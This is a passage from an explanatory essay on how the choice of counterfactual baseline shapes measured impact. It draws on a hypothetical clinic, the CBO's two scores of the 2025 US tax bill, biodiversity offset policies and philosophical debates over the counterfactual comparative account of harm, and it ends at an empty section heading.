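# Counterfactual baselines: how the choice of comparison world shapes the measured impact of an action

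## What is a counterfactual baseline, and why does every impact claim contain one?

A counterfactual baseline is what someone compares an actual outcome with to say what an action achieved. Most often it is what would have happened without the action, which is why it is called "counterfactual", or contrary to fact. Finance ministries need baselines to judge whether a railway is worth building, and epidemiologists need them to say how many deaths smoking causes. In the carbon market, the owners of a forest project sell credits for trees that would otherwise have been cut down, so they can sell more credits if they claim that more trees would have been lost. The size of the reported effect depends on the baseline as much as on the outcome, and the people who choose the baseline often stand to gain from the result.

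Impact is a subtraction:

I = V(actual) − V(baseline)

V stands for whatever the person making the claim values, such as lives, money or tonnes of carbon. Both terms are present even when a claim mentions only one. Suppose 80 people die in a town in the year after a clinic opens there. Anyone who says the clinic saved 20 lives is comparing those 80 deaths with 100, even if they never mention the 100.

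Statisticians define an effect as a comparison. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, considered a unit u, such as a person, a plot of land or a town, and two things that could happen to it, a treatment t and a control c. The effect of the treatment is Y<sub>t</sub>(u) − Y<sub>c</sub>(u), the unit's outcome under the treatment minus the same unit's outcome under the control. An effect is therefore always relative to some other cause. Greenland (2005), in *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, gives the example of smoking a pack a day, which can cause lung cancer relative to not smoking and can prevent it relative to smoking two packs. "The effect of smoking a pack a day" is undefined until the alternative is specified. Doing nothing is one possible alternative, and Greenland treats it as an action like any other, with a value of zero on the scale.

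### The term that nobody can observe

If the clinic opens in the town this year, the register of deaths supplies the first term of the formula, but nobody can record how many people would have died there this year without it. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect. One of Holland's examples is a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. We can observe the child's test score at the end of the year, but not the score the same child would have earned that year on the standard programme.

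Impact claims depend on an assumed baseline even when the effect seems obvious. A person who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on will feel sure of having observed the effect of the switch. Holland argues that this confidence depends on assuming the lamp would otherwise have stayed dark, and that the confidence would disappear if the lamp had been flickering on and off all evening. The assumption is usually a very good one for a lamp, but the equivalent assumption for a clinic, a tax or a forest reserve is much weaker.

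Greenland treats the observed outcome as the baseline outcome plus the effect, and only the sum can be observed. The town's 80 deaths could mean a baseline of 100 with 20 deaths prevented, a baseline of 90 with 10 prevented, or a baseline of 75 with 5 deaths added. The register is equally consistent with all three, so the evidence for choosing among them has to come from somewhere else, usually other towns or other years. Researchers have developed several methods for supplying that evidence, and each replaces the missing observation with an assumption about how closely something they can observe resembles what would have happened without the action.

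### One clinic, five baselines

In a hypothetical town, 100 residents died in the year before a local health authority opened the clinic on 1 January, and 80 died in the year after. Nobody disputes either figure. Measured in lives saved, the clinic's impact is the number of deaths in the baseline minus 80.

| Baseline | Deaths in the baseline | Deaths with the clinic | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
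| Last year | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| The falling trend, carried forward | 85 | 80 | 5 |
| No clinic at all | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| The next-best use of the money | 75 | 80 | −5 |
| The standard the clinic had to meet | 70 | 80 | −10 |

Last year's death count is the easiest baseline to obtain because it is already in the register. Using it to represent this year without the clinic relies on what Holland calls temporal stability, the assumption that the outcome under the control does not depend on when it is measured. This assumption is more plausible for laboratory equipment than for a town. Deaths in this town had been falling by 15 a year for some time, as fewer people smoked and the council demolished its dampest housing. If that trend had continued for one more year, 85 residents would have died without the clinic, so measured against that trend the clinic saved 5 lives.

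However, the past trend does not reflect the retirement of the town's one remaining doctor in December. Without the clinic, the decline would therefore have slowed and 90 people would have died. This is the no-action baseline, the world in which the actor does nothing and everything else continues from there. It is easy to neglect what others would do. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its guidance for officials who appraise spending proposals, calls the corresponding scenario "business as usual" and warns that it "does not mean doing nothing". Other people keep pursuing their own objectives, and public bodies keep spending their existing budgets. In the town without a clinic, some patients would have taken the bus to the hospital in the next valley. An analyst who forgot the bus would set the baseline above 90 deaths and overstate the clinic's effect. The *Green Book* warns that overestimating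 the costs and risks of business as usual makes government action look unduly attractive.

The result is negative against the two remaining baselines. The same money would have bought the town two ambulances, and 75 people would then have died. Compared with that alternative, the clinic's impact is −5 lives, although it harmed none of its patients and the town is better off than it would have been with nothing. The clinic's operator had also signed a contract to bring deaths down to 70, and against that baseline the result is −10 lives. But this baseline comes from a promise and may not describe a possible world. Holland requires that each unit could have undergone either of the causes being compared. If better management would have brought deaths down to 70, then −10 is an impact in the ordinary sense, with the well-run clinic as the alternative. If no clinic could have done so, 70 is only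 a target, and −10 is the amount by which the clinic missed it rather than a number of lives lost.

The authority's press officer could therefore report 20 lives saved while its auditor reported a shortfall of 10, even though both agreed on how many people had died. Philosophers and economists disagree about which alternative is the right one to compare against, and the answer depends partly on what the person asking wants to decide.

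### Choosing the alternative and estimating its outcome

People who disagree about impact often confuse choosing the alternative a claim refers to with estimating what would have happened under it. If the authority's treasurer measures the clinic against the ambulances and its medical director measures it against no clinic, they have chosen different alternatives, and more data will not reconcile their figures. Two statisticians who both mean "no clinic" may still disagree about a matter of fact. If one extends the trend and gets 85, while the other has heard about the doctor's retirement and gets 90, one of them is closer to the truth.

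The same number can be a chosen baseline or an estimate. A resident who wants to know whether the town is healthier than it was a year ago has chosen last year as the baseline, and 100 is the right number for that purpose. An official who uses 100 to say how many people would have died without the clinic is making a poor estimate.

Greenland shows how to calculate this sort of error, using the example of Kosovo, whose autonomy Yugoslavia revoked at the end of the 1980s. To estimate the effect of the revocation on deaths in 1999, one might use mortality in 1988 as a substitute for what mortality would have been in 1999 had Kosovo kept its autonomy. The estimate is wrong by the difference between the two, and mortality might well have changed over those eleven years even without the revocation. For the clinic, the error is 100 − 90, so the official overstates the lives saved by 10, which is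 half of the 20 claimed. Using the trend instead understates them by 5. These errors are easy to calculate only because the example stipulates the 90. In a real town, the error depends on the same unobservable number as the impact, so it has to be estimated too.

Caliendo (2018), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Impact Evaluation*, uses an invented example to show how widely impact estimates can vary even when everyone agrees on the counterfactual. A training programme takes on low-skilled workers, and their employment rate rises from 60% to 75%. Over the same period, the employment rate in the general population rises from 74% to 78%. The counterfactual throughout is the same workers without the training.

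- Comparing the trainees with their own past gives a gain of 15 percentage points.
- Comparing them with the population afterwards gives a loss of 3.
- Subtracting the population's rise of 4 points from the trainees' rise of 15 gives a gain of 11.
- Comparing them with similar workers whom a lottery had left out of the programme, 67% of whom found work, gives a gain of 8.

The four methods give different estimates of the trainees' employment rate without the programme: 60%, 78%, 64% and 67%. The lottery is the most trustworthy because it compares low-skilled workers with other low-skilled workers. Only 30% of the general population in the example is low-skilled, so its employment rate is a poor guide to how the trainees would have fared.

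Researchers can avoid confusing the choice of baseline with the estimate by stating the choice first. In *What Is Your Estimand?*, Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart ask that every quantitative study define its estimand, the quantity it sets out to learn, in terms that do not depend on any statistical model, before discussing how to estimate it. Philosophers make a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) separates what counterfactual statements mean from how experience could justify them.

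A baseline has to specify an action, or at least a course of events definite enough to have consequences. An outcome is not enough, because many different histories can lead to it. Greenland discusses a lifelong heavy smoker who develops lung cancer at 51 and dies of it at 54, and asks how much longer he would have lived if he had not died of lung cancer. The answer depends on what would have prevented that death. If someone had persuaded him never to start smoking, he might have lived for decades, because his risk of heart disease would also have been lower. If a new chemotherapy had cured the tumour, a heart attack caused by his smoking might have killed him within months. "No clinic" can be too vague in the same way. If the authority had never proposed a clinic, the retiring doctor might have looked for a successor. If it had announced one and cancelled it in November, the doctor would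 have seen no need to look, and the town would have started the year without a doctor. More people would probably have died in the second case.

### Additionality, timing and a clash of terms

A result is *additional* if it would not have happened without the action credited with it. The UK government's guidance pairs additionality with *deadweight*, meaning outcomes that would have happened anyway, and gives the example of a scheme to promote an industry that was already growing. Of the 20 fewer deaths in the town since last year, 10 are additional and 10 are deadweight. Additionality compares a result only with the no-action baseline, so it doesn't show whether the money could have done more elsewhere. All 10 lives saved by the clinic are additional, even though spending the money on ambulances would have saved 15.

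Baselines also differ in when people draw them up. An *ex ante* baseline is a prediction made before the outcome is known, and an *ex post* baseline is an estimate made afterwards from comparable cases in which nobody took the action. If the authority's planners extended the trend before the clinic opened and wrote 85 into their proposal, their baseline was ex ante. An evaluator who later found that similar towns with a retired doctor and no clinic had averaged 90 deaths would have an ex post baseline. The evaluator has more information than the planners had, because the comparison towns also experienced the year's other events, such as a mild winter. Both baselines are still estimates, since nobody could observe the town that year without its clinic.

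The UK government advises officials to report the costs and benefits of each option in absolute terms, whichever kind of baseline they use, and to avoid setting business as usual to zero. Reporting "80 deaths with the clinic, 90 without" lets readers question the estimate of 90, which "ten lives saved" leaves out.

The word "baseline" can mislead, because many evaluators use it for measurements taken before a programme starts. Caliendo lists collecting "baseline data" among the early stages of designing a programme. *Selecting among counterfactual methods to evaluate conservation interventions* (O'Garra, Martin and colleagues, 2025) uses the word both for observations from before an intervention and for the disputed comparisons behind forest carbon credits. *Starting measurement* is a clearer name for the early data. Last year's count of 100 deaths is a starting measurement, and it becomes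 a baseline only when somebody subtracts this year's count from it.

Sometimes that subtraction is sound. BetterEvaluation's guidance page *Logically constructed counterfactual* allows evaluators to use a starting measurement as the counterfactual where it is reasonable to assume that nothing would have changed without the intervention. Its example, taken from a World Bank review, is a Finnish water project that put pumps in villages. Households then spent less time fetching water, and nothing else could plausibly have shortened the walk. By contrast, deaths in a town have many causes, several of which were already changing before the clinic opened.

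## How far can the baseline alone move the measured value?

In the hypothetical town, the clinic's measured impact ranged from 20 lives saved to a shortfall of 10. In a real case from the US Senate in June 2025, a change of baseline lowered the measured cost of a tax bill by about $3.8 trillion, turning a large cost into a saving.

### One tax bill, two scores

The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 cut taxes and set the cuts for individuals to expire at the end of 2025. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 made those cuts permanent, added new ones and reduced spending on health care and food assistance. Before the Senate voted on its version, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that serves Congress, estimated the cost of that version against two baselines.

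CBO (2025) estimated that the tax bill would reduce deficits by $507.6 billion between 2025 and 2034 relative to what senators called "current policy", in which the expiring 2017 tax cuts continue. Spending would fall by $1,336 billion and revenue by $829 billion. Relative to "current law", in which the 2017 cuts expire on schedule and tax revenue rises, the same bill would add nearly $3.3 trillion to deficits, according to Bloomberg's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025). Revenue would fall by $4.5 trillion and spending by $1.2 trillion.

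The two scores describe the same future. Call the total deficit over the decade under current law L, in trillions of dollars. With the bill, the total is L + 3.3. If the 2017 cuts simply continue, it is L + 3.8. The scores are then:

- Against current law: (L + 3.3) − L = +3.3
- Against current policy: (L + 3.3) − (L + 3.8) = −0.5

The two scores differ by $3.8 trillion, the cost of continuing 26 provisions of the 2017 act. The first score counts that cost as an effect of the bill, while the second leaves it out because its baseline already assumes the provisions continue.

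The gap between the current-law and current-policy estimates barely changed as the bill was revised. CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025), a letter to a senator, gives both figures for the part of the bill that contained the tax changes. For the final law, CBO (2025) estimated that deficits would increase by $3,394 billion against current law. Against current policy, the final law would reduce deficits by $366 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *CBO says 'big, beautiful bill' will add $3.4 trillion to deficits*.

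| Change in deficits, 2025–2034, in trillions of dollars | Against current law | Against current policy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, late June | +3.3 | −0.5 | 3.8 |
| Its Finance Committee title alone | +3.5 | −0.3 | 3.8 |
| Final law | +3.4 | −0.4 | 3.8 |

Estimates that shared a baseline differed much less. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, used its own models to score the bill against current law. Its *Senate-Passed Reconciliation Bill* (2025) gives $3,211 billion for the text that became law, which is $183 billion below CBO's figure. That difference is about a twentieth of the gap between the baselines.

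### Who set the second baseline, and why it mattered

Lindsey Graham, the Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, set the current-policy baseline. CBO must build its ordinary baseline on assumptions laid down in statute, but Graham relied on two other texts. One was the budget resolution Congress adopted in April, which let the chairman adjust budget levels for bills that used "more realistic assumptions regarding current tax policy" (Congressional Record, *Concurrent Resolution on the Budget for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2025). The other was section 312 of the Congressional Budget Act, under which the Budget Committee's estimates determine the levels used to enforce budget rules. A committee spokesperson said section 312 gave Graham "the authority to set the baseline" (Deseret News, *Republicans tinker with budget projections*, 2025).

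The choice of baseline mattered because the bill had to pass two tests. Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority. The April resolution allowed the Finance Committee to add at most $1.5 trillion to deficits over the decade, and the Senate's Byrd rule bars provisions that increase deficits after that decade. Measured against current law, the committee's part of the bill failed both tests, because it added nearly $3.5 trillion and kept increasing deficits after 2034. It passed both when measured against current policy. Without the current-policy baseline, Republicans would have had to rewrite large parts of the bill, according to The Hill's *Democrats fail to overturn ruling that tax cuts in GOP megabill don't add to deficit*. On 30 June the Senate voted twice, 53 to 47 each time, to uphold rulings that allowed the use of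 Graham's numbers.

Republicans argued that the bill mostly left taxes where they were. In the debate (Congressional Record, 2025), majority leader John Thune said it would prevent a tax increase of more than $4 trillion. Finance Committee chair Mike Crapo said the current-law score only restated that the government collects $4 trillion more if it raises taxes by $4 trillion. In the April resolution, Republicans also sought, for consistency, to treat tax cuts like the many large spending programmes that CBO's ordinary baseline assumes will continue past their expiry dates.

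The House Budget Committee Democrats' *Current Policy Baseline Explainer* replies that Republicans chose the expiry dates in 2017 because a permanent cut would have broken the Byrd rule. This is a serious objection to the second baseline, because neither score that counted towards the Senate's limits included the cost of the individual cuts after 2025. The 2017 score left it out because the cuts were due to end, and the 2025 score left it out because the baseline assumed they would continue.

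The 2025 law's tax deduction for tips ends after 2028, and CBO scored it that way. American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill* reports that making such temporary provisions permanent would add $858 billion, but a future chairman could again use a current-policy baseline to score their extension at zero.

The two parties also disagreed about precedent. Thune said Jeff Zients, an Obama administration official, had used a current-policy baseline in 2012 to make earlier tax cuts permanent. Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Budget Committee, answered that the 2012 estimate used current law and that no chairman had ever set a baseline this way in reconciliation. House Democrats put the official 2012 estimate at about $4 trillion. Both accounts of 2012 could be true, since a White House can argue from one baseline while CBO scores against another.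 But only the official score counts towards a Senate limit, so 2012 is weak support for what Graham did.

### The action drops out of the difference

The same arithmetic applies to any action and any pair of baselines, b<sub>1</sub> and b<sub>2</sub>. If I<sub>1</sub> and I<sub>2</sub> are the impacts measured against each, then

I<sub>2</sub> − I<sub>1</sub> = [V(actual) − V(b<sub>2</sub>)] − [V(actual) − V(b<sub>1</sub>)] = V(b<sub>1</sub>) − V(b<sub>2</sub>)

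When only the baseline changes, V(actual) cancels, so the change in measured impact does not depend on the action. For the tax bill the change is L − (L + 3.8), or −3.8, and it would be the same for a fisheries bill measured against the same two baselines. *Reconciling multiple counterfactuals when evaluating biodiversity conservation impact in social-ecological systems* (Bull, Strange and colleagues, 2020) states the same result for conservation projects: when two people assume different counterfactuals, their estimates of impact differ by exactly the difference between the counterfactuals, whatever happens to the wildlife.

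When the gap between plausible baselines is larger than the action's effect, the reported impact depends more on the baseline than on the action. Rival estimates of the lives saved by COVID-19 vaccines show how wide that gap can be. Even the sign of the impact is in doubt when the actual outcome falls between two plausible baselines. The tax bill's outcome of L + 3.3 falls between baselines of L and L + 3.8, and the clinic's 80 deaths fall between baselines of 70 and 100.

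### When the baseline cancels

The baseline does no harm to a decision-maker who compares several options with the same one. For options x and y and a shared baseline b,

I(x) − I(y) = [V(x) − V(b)] − [V(y) − V(b)] = V(x) − V(y)

When two options are compared against the same baseline, V(b) cancels out, so the difference between their impacts is the same whichever baseline is used. In the town from the earlier example, 80 people die with the clinic and 75 with the ambulances. Against a baseline of 90 deaths, the clinic saves 10 lives and the ambulances save 15. Against a baseline of 100, they save 20 and 25. The ambulances save five more lives in both cases, so the health authority can choose them without knowing how many people would have died if it had done nothing.

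Suppose a senator is choosing between the bill and letting the 2017 cuts expire. Measured against current law, expiry leaves deficits unchanged and the bill adds $3.3 trillion. Measured against current policy, expiry cuts deficits by $3.8 trillion and the bill cuts them by $0.5 trillion. Either way, the bill leaves deficits $3.3 trillion higher than expiry does. The half-trillion-dollar "saving" misleads only readers who don't also see the score for expiry.

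The proof assumes that all the options share one baseline and are compared by subtraction. Many uses of impact figures don't meet both conditions. A threshold compares a single option with a fixed number, so moving the baseline has the same effect as moving the threshold, as with the Finance Committee's $1.5 trillion limit. Payments can also depend on the baseline. If the government paid the clinic £1,000 for each life saved and there were 80 deaths, the clinic would receive £10,000 against a baseline of 90 deaths and £20,000 against a baseline of 100. Sellers of inflated carbon credits profit in the same way.

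Changing the baseline can even reverse a ranking when impact is measured as a ratio. Suppose the clinic costs £1 million and a larger one, with which 75 people would die, costs £2 million. If 90 people would have died without either, the small clinic saves 10 lives per million pounds and the large one saves 7.5. If only 82 would have died, the figures are 2 and 3.5, so the large clinic ranks higher. The large clinic saves five more lives than the small one under both baselines, because the baseline cancels when one total is subtracted from the other, but it doesn't cancel when each total is first divided by a different cost.

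Comparisons between actors are misleading when each uses its own baseline. For example, one town has 80 deaths, compares them with last year's 100, and reports 20 lives saved. An otherwise identical town has 75 deaths, compares them with the 85 projected from a falling trend, and reports 10 lives saved. The second town reports half the impact even though it had fewer deaths.

Assigning credit for a past result raises the same difficulty, because people can agree on what happened and still disagree about the baseline. In 2010, governments set a target of protecting 10% of the world's coastal and marine areas by 2020, and the protected area then grew. Bull and colleagues imagine one observer who extends the pre-2010 trend in a straight line and credits the target with all the growth above it. Another fits an exponential curve to the whole 18-year record, finds that it matches what happened,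 and concludes that the target achieved nothing. But a curve fitted partly to years after 2010 will absorb some of any effect the target had. The straight line could give the target too much credit, because growth may already have been speeding up.

### No net loss compared with what?

Maron, Brownlie and colleagues (2018) report in *The many meanings of no net loss in environmental policy* that more than 80 countries have or allow policies that require "no net loss" of biodiversity. A developer who clears habitat must produce an equivalent gain elsewhere, called an offset. They point out that "no net loss" has no meaning until someone specifies the comparison, and suggest that most non-specialists take it to mean there will be no less nature than there is now. Simmonds et al. (2019) call this absolute no net loss and note that it is rarely the goal of offset policies for individual projects.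 Those policies often rest on the assumption that habitat would keep disappearing even without the project, so protecting an existing forest counts as a gain because it averts a loss.

Suppose a region has two forests of 100 hectares each. Officials assume that half of any unprotected forest will disappear within 20 years. A developer clears the first forest and pays to protect the second, so 100 hectares remain after 20 years. Suppose also that only a tenth of each forest would have disappeared had the developer done nothing.

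| Baseline | Hectares in the baseline after 20 years | Hectares with the trade | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's forest | 200 | 100 | −100 |
| What would really have happened | 180 | 100 | −80 |
| What officials assumed | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The trade achieves no net loss against the officials' baseline, even though half the forest disappears. With an accurate baseline, the developer would have had to protect 900 hectares to make up for clearing 100, because protecting a hectare would prevent the loss of only a tenth of a hectare.

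The invented rates are close to real ones. Bull and colleagues report that the offset policy in the Australian state of Victoria assumed an average loss of 3.12% a year, while recent deforestation there was 0.45% a year. Compounded over 20 years, the first rate removes 47% of a forest and the second 9%. The assumed rate was also higher than recent deforestation in the other five policies they list, though by much less in Queensland, at 1.00% against 0.60%. Deforestation rates miss habitat that degrades while the trees stay standing, but degradation would have to be severe to explain a gap as wide as Victoria's.

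These figures come from *Locking in loss* (2015), in which Maron, Bull and colleagues examined Australian offset policies and found that nearly all used declining baselines. They worry that when a baseline assumes decline, a trade that works exactly as intended delivers that decline. The economist David Pannell makes the same point in *Environmental offsets 5* (Pannell Discussions, 2025), warning that the rate of decline officials assume at the cleared site "will become the reality". He hopes that a South Australian rule requiring benefits 10% greater than the damage will prevent this, but the rule cannot do so where offsets only protect existing forest. In the invented region, the developer would protect 110 hectares instead of 100, and 210 hectares of forest would still shrink to 110.

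A declining baseline is appropriate if the forest would have shrunk without the project, because the comparison then shows what the project itself did. Maron and her co-authors accept such baselines for policies that cover particular projects, but they insist that the baseline leave out the development the policy is supposed to control. Otherwise, a government can claim a net gain because developers cleared 99 hectares when they would have cleared 100 without the policy.

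## Which alternative is the right one to compare with?

The US Senate chose its baseline by a vote, but philosophers have looked for one that is correct whoever chooses it, mostly by asking what it means to harm someone. The most popular answer is the *counterfactual comparative account*, which says that an event harms a person if they would have been better off without it, and benefits them if they would have been worse off. This is the formula for impact applied to one person, where V is the person's well-being, the baseline is the world without the event, and a harm is a negative impact.

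The account is usually about harm on balance. Eggleston (2025) observes in *Some Acts Really Harm* that a parent who holds a struggling child still for a vaccination harms the child in one respect but probably not on balance.

### When something else would have struck anyway

The best-known problem for the account is *preemption*, in which one cause produces a bad outcome that another would otherwise have produced. In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman imagines two gangsters from rival organisations who both have orders to kill a politician named Paul. One of them kills Paul, knowing that the other, Rivaille, would otherwise do it. Paul dies both in the actual world and in the world without that killing, so on this account the impact is zero and the killer has done Paul no harm, a conclusion hardly anyone believes on first hearing.

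The second attacker can also be the same person as the first. In a case invented by the philosopher Alastair Norcross, the basketball coach Bobby Knight chokes a philosopher who has annoyed him, but would otherwise have done something much worse (in a later retelling, dismembered him). On the counterfactual comparative account, Knight has benefited the man by choking him. Eggleston calls this preposterous and points out that the more malevolent people are, the more of their bad acts will count as benefits, because they would otherwise have done something worse. Similarly, a kind person's good acts can count as harms. Immerman describes someone who cheers up a sad friend with a few kind words. On this account, the kind words harmed her because the speaker would otherwise have offered to take her out for a meal, which she would have enjoyed more.

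A self-interested speaker could easily exploit this. Only Knight knows what he would have done next, and he loses nothing by saying "I would have done worse." A reputation for violence even makes the claim more believable, just as it helps make threats work.

The way a speaker describes an act can also change the answer. In Thieme's *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, a jealous woman named Jill punches a film star named Jack, disfiguring him and ruining his career. If she had not punched him, she would have shot him dead, so the punch benefited him. But if she had not *attacked* him, she would have left him alone, so the attack harmed him. The punch and the attack are the same act, so Jill's lawyer could describe it as a punch and Jack's as an attack, and both could apply the counterfactual comparison correctly. Thieme therefore counts only sets of alternatives that bear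 directly on the questions a situation raises about what would be good for the person affected. In this case, that includes attacking or not attacking but excludes punching or not punching. This settles the dispute only if both sides agree on which question the situation raises.

### Nine people out of ten

Norcross drew a more radical conclusion in *Morality by Degrees* (2020), arguing that at bottom no act is simply good or harmful, only better or worse than some other act. One case behind this view is Burning Building, in which fire has trapped ten people and a woman called Agent can bring them out one at a time, at some risk and with a good deal of pain. She rescues nine and then stops, exhausted and burned, although she could have gone back for the tenth. She saved nine more people than if she had rescued nobody, but one fewer than if she had rescued everybody. It seems wrong to call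 what she did bad, and not quite right to call it good without qualification. Asking what would have happened if she had not rescued nine people does not help, because she might have rescued eight, or ten, or none.

Button Pusher applies the same idea to harm. Agent stumbles on an experiment in which a scientist is about to torture a man called Victim. The scientist hands her a panel of buttons numbered 0 to 99. If she presses nothing for thirty seconds, Victim will suffer agony. Agent presses 99, which reduces the agony slightly, although each lower button would have reduced it slightly more, down to 0, which would have spared him completely.

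On the counterfactual comparative account, whether Agent harmed Victim depends on how his pain compares with what it would have been if she had not pressed 99. Norcross considers three alternatives. Agent might have sat still, she might never have been there, or she might have done whatever she was most likely to do instead, which is the reading that made Knight a benefactor. In the first two cases, nobody would have pressed a button and Victim would have suffered a little more, so Agent benefited him by pressing 99. Norcross finds this unacceptable because she could have pressed 0 just as easily.

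His replacement is a form of *contextualism*. An act harms someone if it leaves that person worse off than the "appropriate alternative" would have, and the conversation about the act helps to determine which alternative is appropriate. In Norcross's example, a father leaves his son half of his estate. The son would have inherited all of it without a will, but he has been a bad son and deserves none. "The will harmed him" may be true among people who have been discussing the son's plans for investing the whole estate, while "the will benefited him" may be true among people who have been discussing how badly he treated his father. Many ordinary words depend on context in this way. *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (Norcross 2025), a reply to critics, gives the example of the basketball player Steve Nash, who at six feet three inches is tall for a Canadian man but not for a professional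 player.

Contextualism explains why people who agree about every fact can still argue over whether an act did good. It also lets a speaker try to change that judgment by bringing up a different alternative. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong imagines a defence lawyer who tells the court that a client did a good deed because he killed only three people when he could have killed five. The judge and jury have to pay attention to the lawyer, so they are now considering the alternative in which five people die. If attention alone made an alternative appropriate, the lawyer could make the killings count as a good deed just by mentioning a worse crime.

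Norcross disagrees. He distinguishes the alternatives people happen to be thinking about from the appropriate one, and holds that a speaker cannot choose the appropriate one alone because shared moral expectations help determine it. In Button Pusher, he says, it is hard to imagine a conversation in which pressing 0 would not be the appropriate alternative, because it is hard to imagine people accepting suffering that anyone could so easily have prevented.

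This is a fair answer to the lawyer, but Norcross gives no general rule for finding the appropriate alternative, and Sinnott-Armstrong argues that none is available. A rule based on what people morally ought to consider would be circular, because the theory is supposed to explain moral judgements. A rule based on what people normally do would let lazy firefighters lower the standard for rescues. And if shared expectations set the standard, a speaker can choose an audience with low ones. In Norcross's own example, a politician proposes to bring back public executions for theft, a crowd cheers, and she says "my proposal is popular", which is true in front of that crowd. The head of a failing charity could likewise make "we did a lot of good" true by saying it only to people who expected nothing.

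### In defence of the standard account

In a 2025 symposium on Norcross's book in the journal *Utilitas*, Eggleston defends the counterfactual comparative account. He gives up the reading that makes Knight a benefactor and keeps the other two, which compare the action with what would have happened if the agent had been inactive or absent. On both readings, pressing 99 benefited Victim, and Eggleston accepts that. Agent did almost the worst thing she could, and only a monster would have chosen 99, but these criticisms are compatible with the verdict that Victim was slightly better off because of her.

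Eggleston supports this by reversing the case. Vincent is about to enjoy extreme pleasure. Angela can do nothing or press a button that reduces it. Button 99 reduces it slightly, and button 0 removes it completely. She presses 99. By Norcross's reasoning she benefited Vincent, since he ended up with great pleasure and she could have left him with none. Eggleston thinks she obviously harmed him by taking away a bit of pleasure he was going to have. He also adds eleven buttons to the original panel, ten of which would make Victim's agony worse than if Agent did nothing. Pressing 99 now looks more like a kindness. He argues that if the extra buttons change a contextualist's verdict, the verdict depends too much on options nobody took.

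Norcross answers that the extra buttons change nothing, because 0 is still there and easy to press. His stronger reply adds a character called Back-Up, who was standing near the panel and wandered off on seeing Agent sit down at it. If Agent had never come, the scientist would have given Back-Up the choice, and Back-Up would have pressed 0. In the table, Victim's pain is the number of the button pressed, or 100 if no button is pressed.

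| What pressing 99 is compared with | Victim's pain in that case | His pain in that case if Back-Up was nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sits still | 100 | 100 |
| Agent was never there | 100 | 0 |
| Agent presses 0 | 0 | 0 |

With Back-Up in the story, Agent benefited Victim by one point if the baseline is her inactivity and harmed him by 99 points if the baseline is her absence. At most one of these baselines can give the correct account of harm, and Eggleston does not say which.

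Any no-action baseline has the same gap. The health authority's plan for a clinic also drove away a Back-Up, the successor whom the town's retiring doctor might otherwise have looked for. An organisation that has scared away everyone else who might have helped will prefer to compare its work with a world in which it exists but does nothing, while its critics will prefer one in which it never existed.

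The two philosophers also disagree about language. On Norcross's view, a person could truthfully say, "Yesterday I called the act harmful, and that was true, but the act was not harmful." To Eggleston, this sounds as plainly false as making the same claim about whether an act took place in Colorado. Norcross compares "harmful" with "here", since "it happened here" can be true when said in one town and false when repeated in the next. He adds that such cases would be rare, because poking Eggleston in the eye with a sharp stick would count as harming him in almost any conversation. This reply shows that "harm" could work as Norcross says, but whether it does depends largely on how odd the sentence sounds, and Eggleston himself describes the dispute as mostly a clash of intuitions.

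If pressing 99 was a benefit but that does nothing to excuse Agent, Eggleston has to concede that calling it a benefit gives people no information they need. This is Norcross's most useful point for anyone who reports impact. A list of the buttons and what each would have done already contains everything relevant to judging her choice. But the word still affects people who have not seen the list. On Eggleston's account, Agent could truthfully write in her annual report that she reduced a torture victim's suffering.

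### Leaving people alone

Immerman also wants a single baseline. On his "worse than nothing" account, an act harms a person who would have fared better if the agent had simply not acted on them. This applies the no-action baseline to one person. Knight harmed his victim because the victim would have been better off if Knight had left him in peace, even if Knight would not in fact have done so. The kind words did no harm, because without them the friend would have stayed sad. In another well-known case, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then decides to keep them. Robin is no worse off than if Batman had done nothing, so Batman failed to benefit him but did not harm him.

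A companion paper, Immerman's *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, sets out three conditions for a good baseline. It should hold outside factors constant. It should replace the act with something neutral, so that an act cannot look good merely because the alternative was terrible. And it should allow for cases where people have a duty to cause harm, or break a duty without causing any. Doing nothing meets all three conditions, and the second is an advance because it stops Knight's temper from affecting the calculation.

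Comparing with a world where the agent does nothing still leaves in what other people would have done. If Paul's killer had done nothing, Rivaille would have killed Paul, so by this comparison the killer still did him no harm. Immerman answers that rival accounts do no better here, which is true of the counterfactual comparative account but not of all of them. He also compares the killer with someone who pushes a pedestrian out of the path of one car and, by bad luck, into the path of another. The pedestrian would have died anyway, and Immerman thinks the push neither harmed nor benefited her. He says it is hard to see why Paul's case should be different. Where several people act, he suggests asking about all of their actions together. Suppose two gangsters hunt down a witness, and one poisons him so that he is unconscious when the other stabs him. Each act on its own spared the witness something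 worse, but if neither gangster had acted, he would have lived. This suggestion works for partners but doesn't help in Paul's case, because Rivaille never touched him.

Neglect is another difficulty for this account. It implies that someone who adopts a dog and then ignores it has failed to benefit the dog but has not harmed it. Immerman accepts this and says that a failure to benefit can be worse than many harms.

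Under this account, a speaker can also change whether an act counts as a harm or a benefit by choosing where the act begins. Suppose Batman gives Robin the clubs and later takes them back. Immerman says Batman's actions as a whole left Robin no worse off than if Batman had done nothing, but taking the clubs back harmed him. He also considers a man who poisons a drink, changes his mind and knocks the glass out of his victim's hand. Knocking the glass away benefited the victim, so the poisoner can claim to have saved a life if he counts only what he did after poisoning the drink.

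### How things were before

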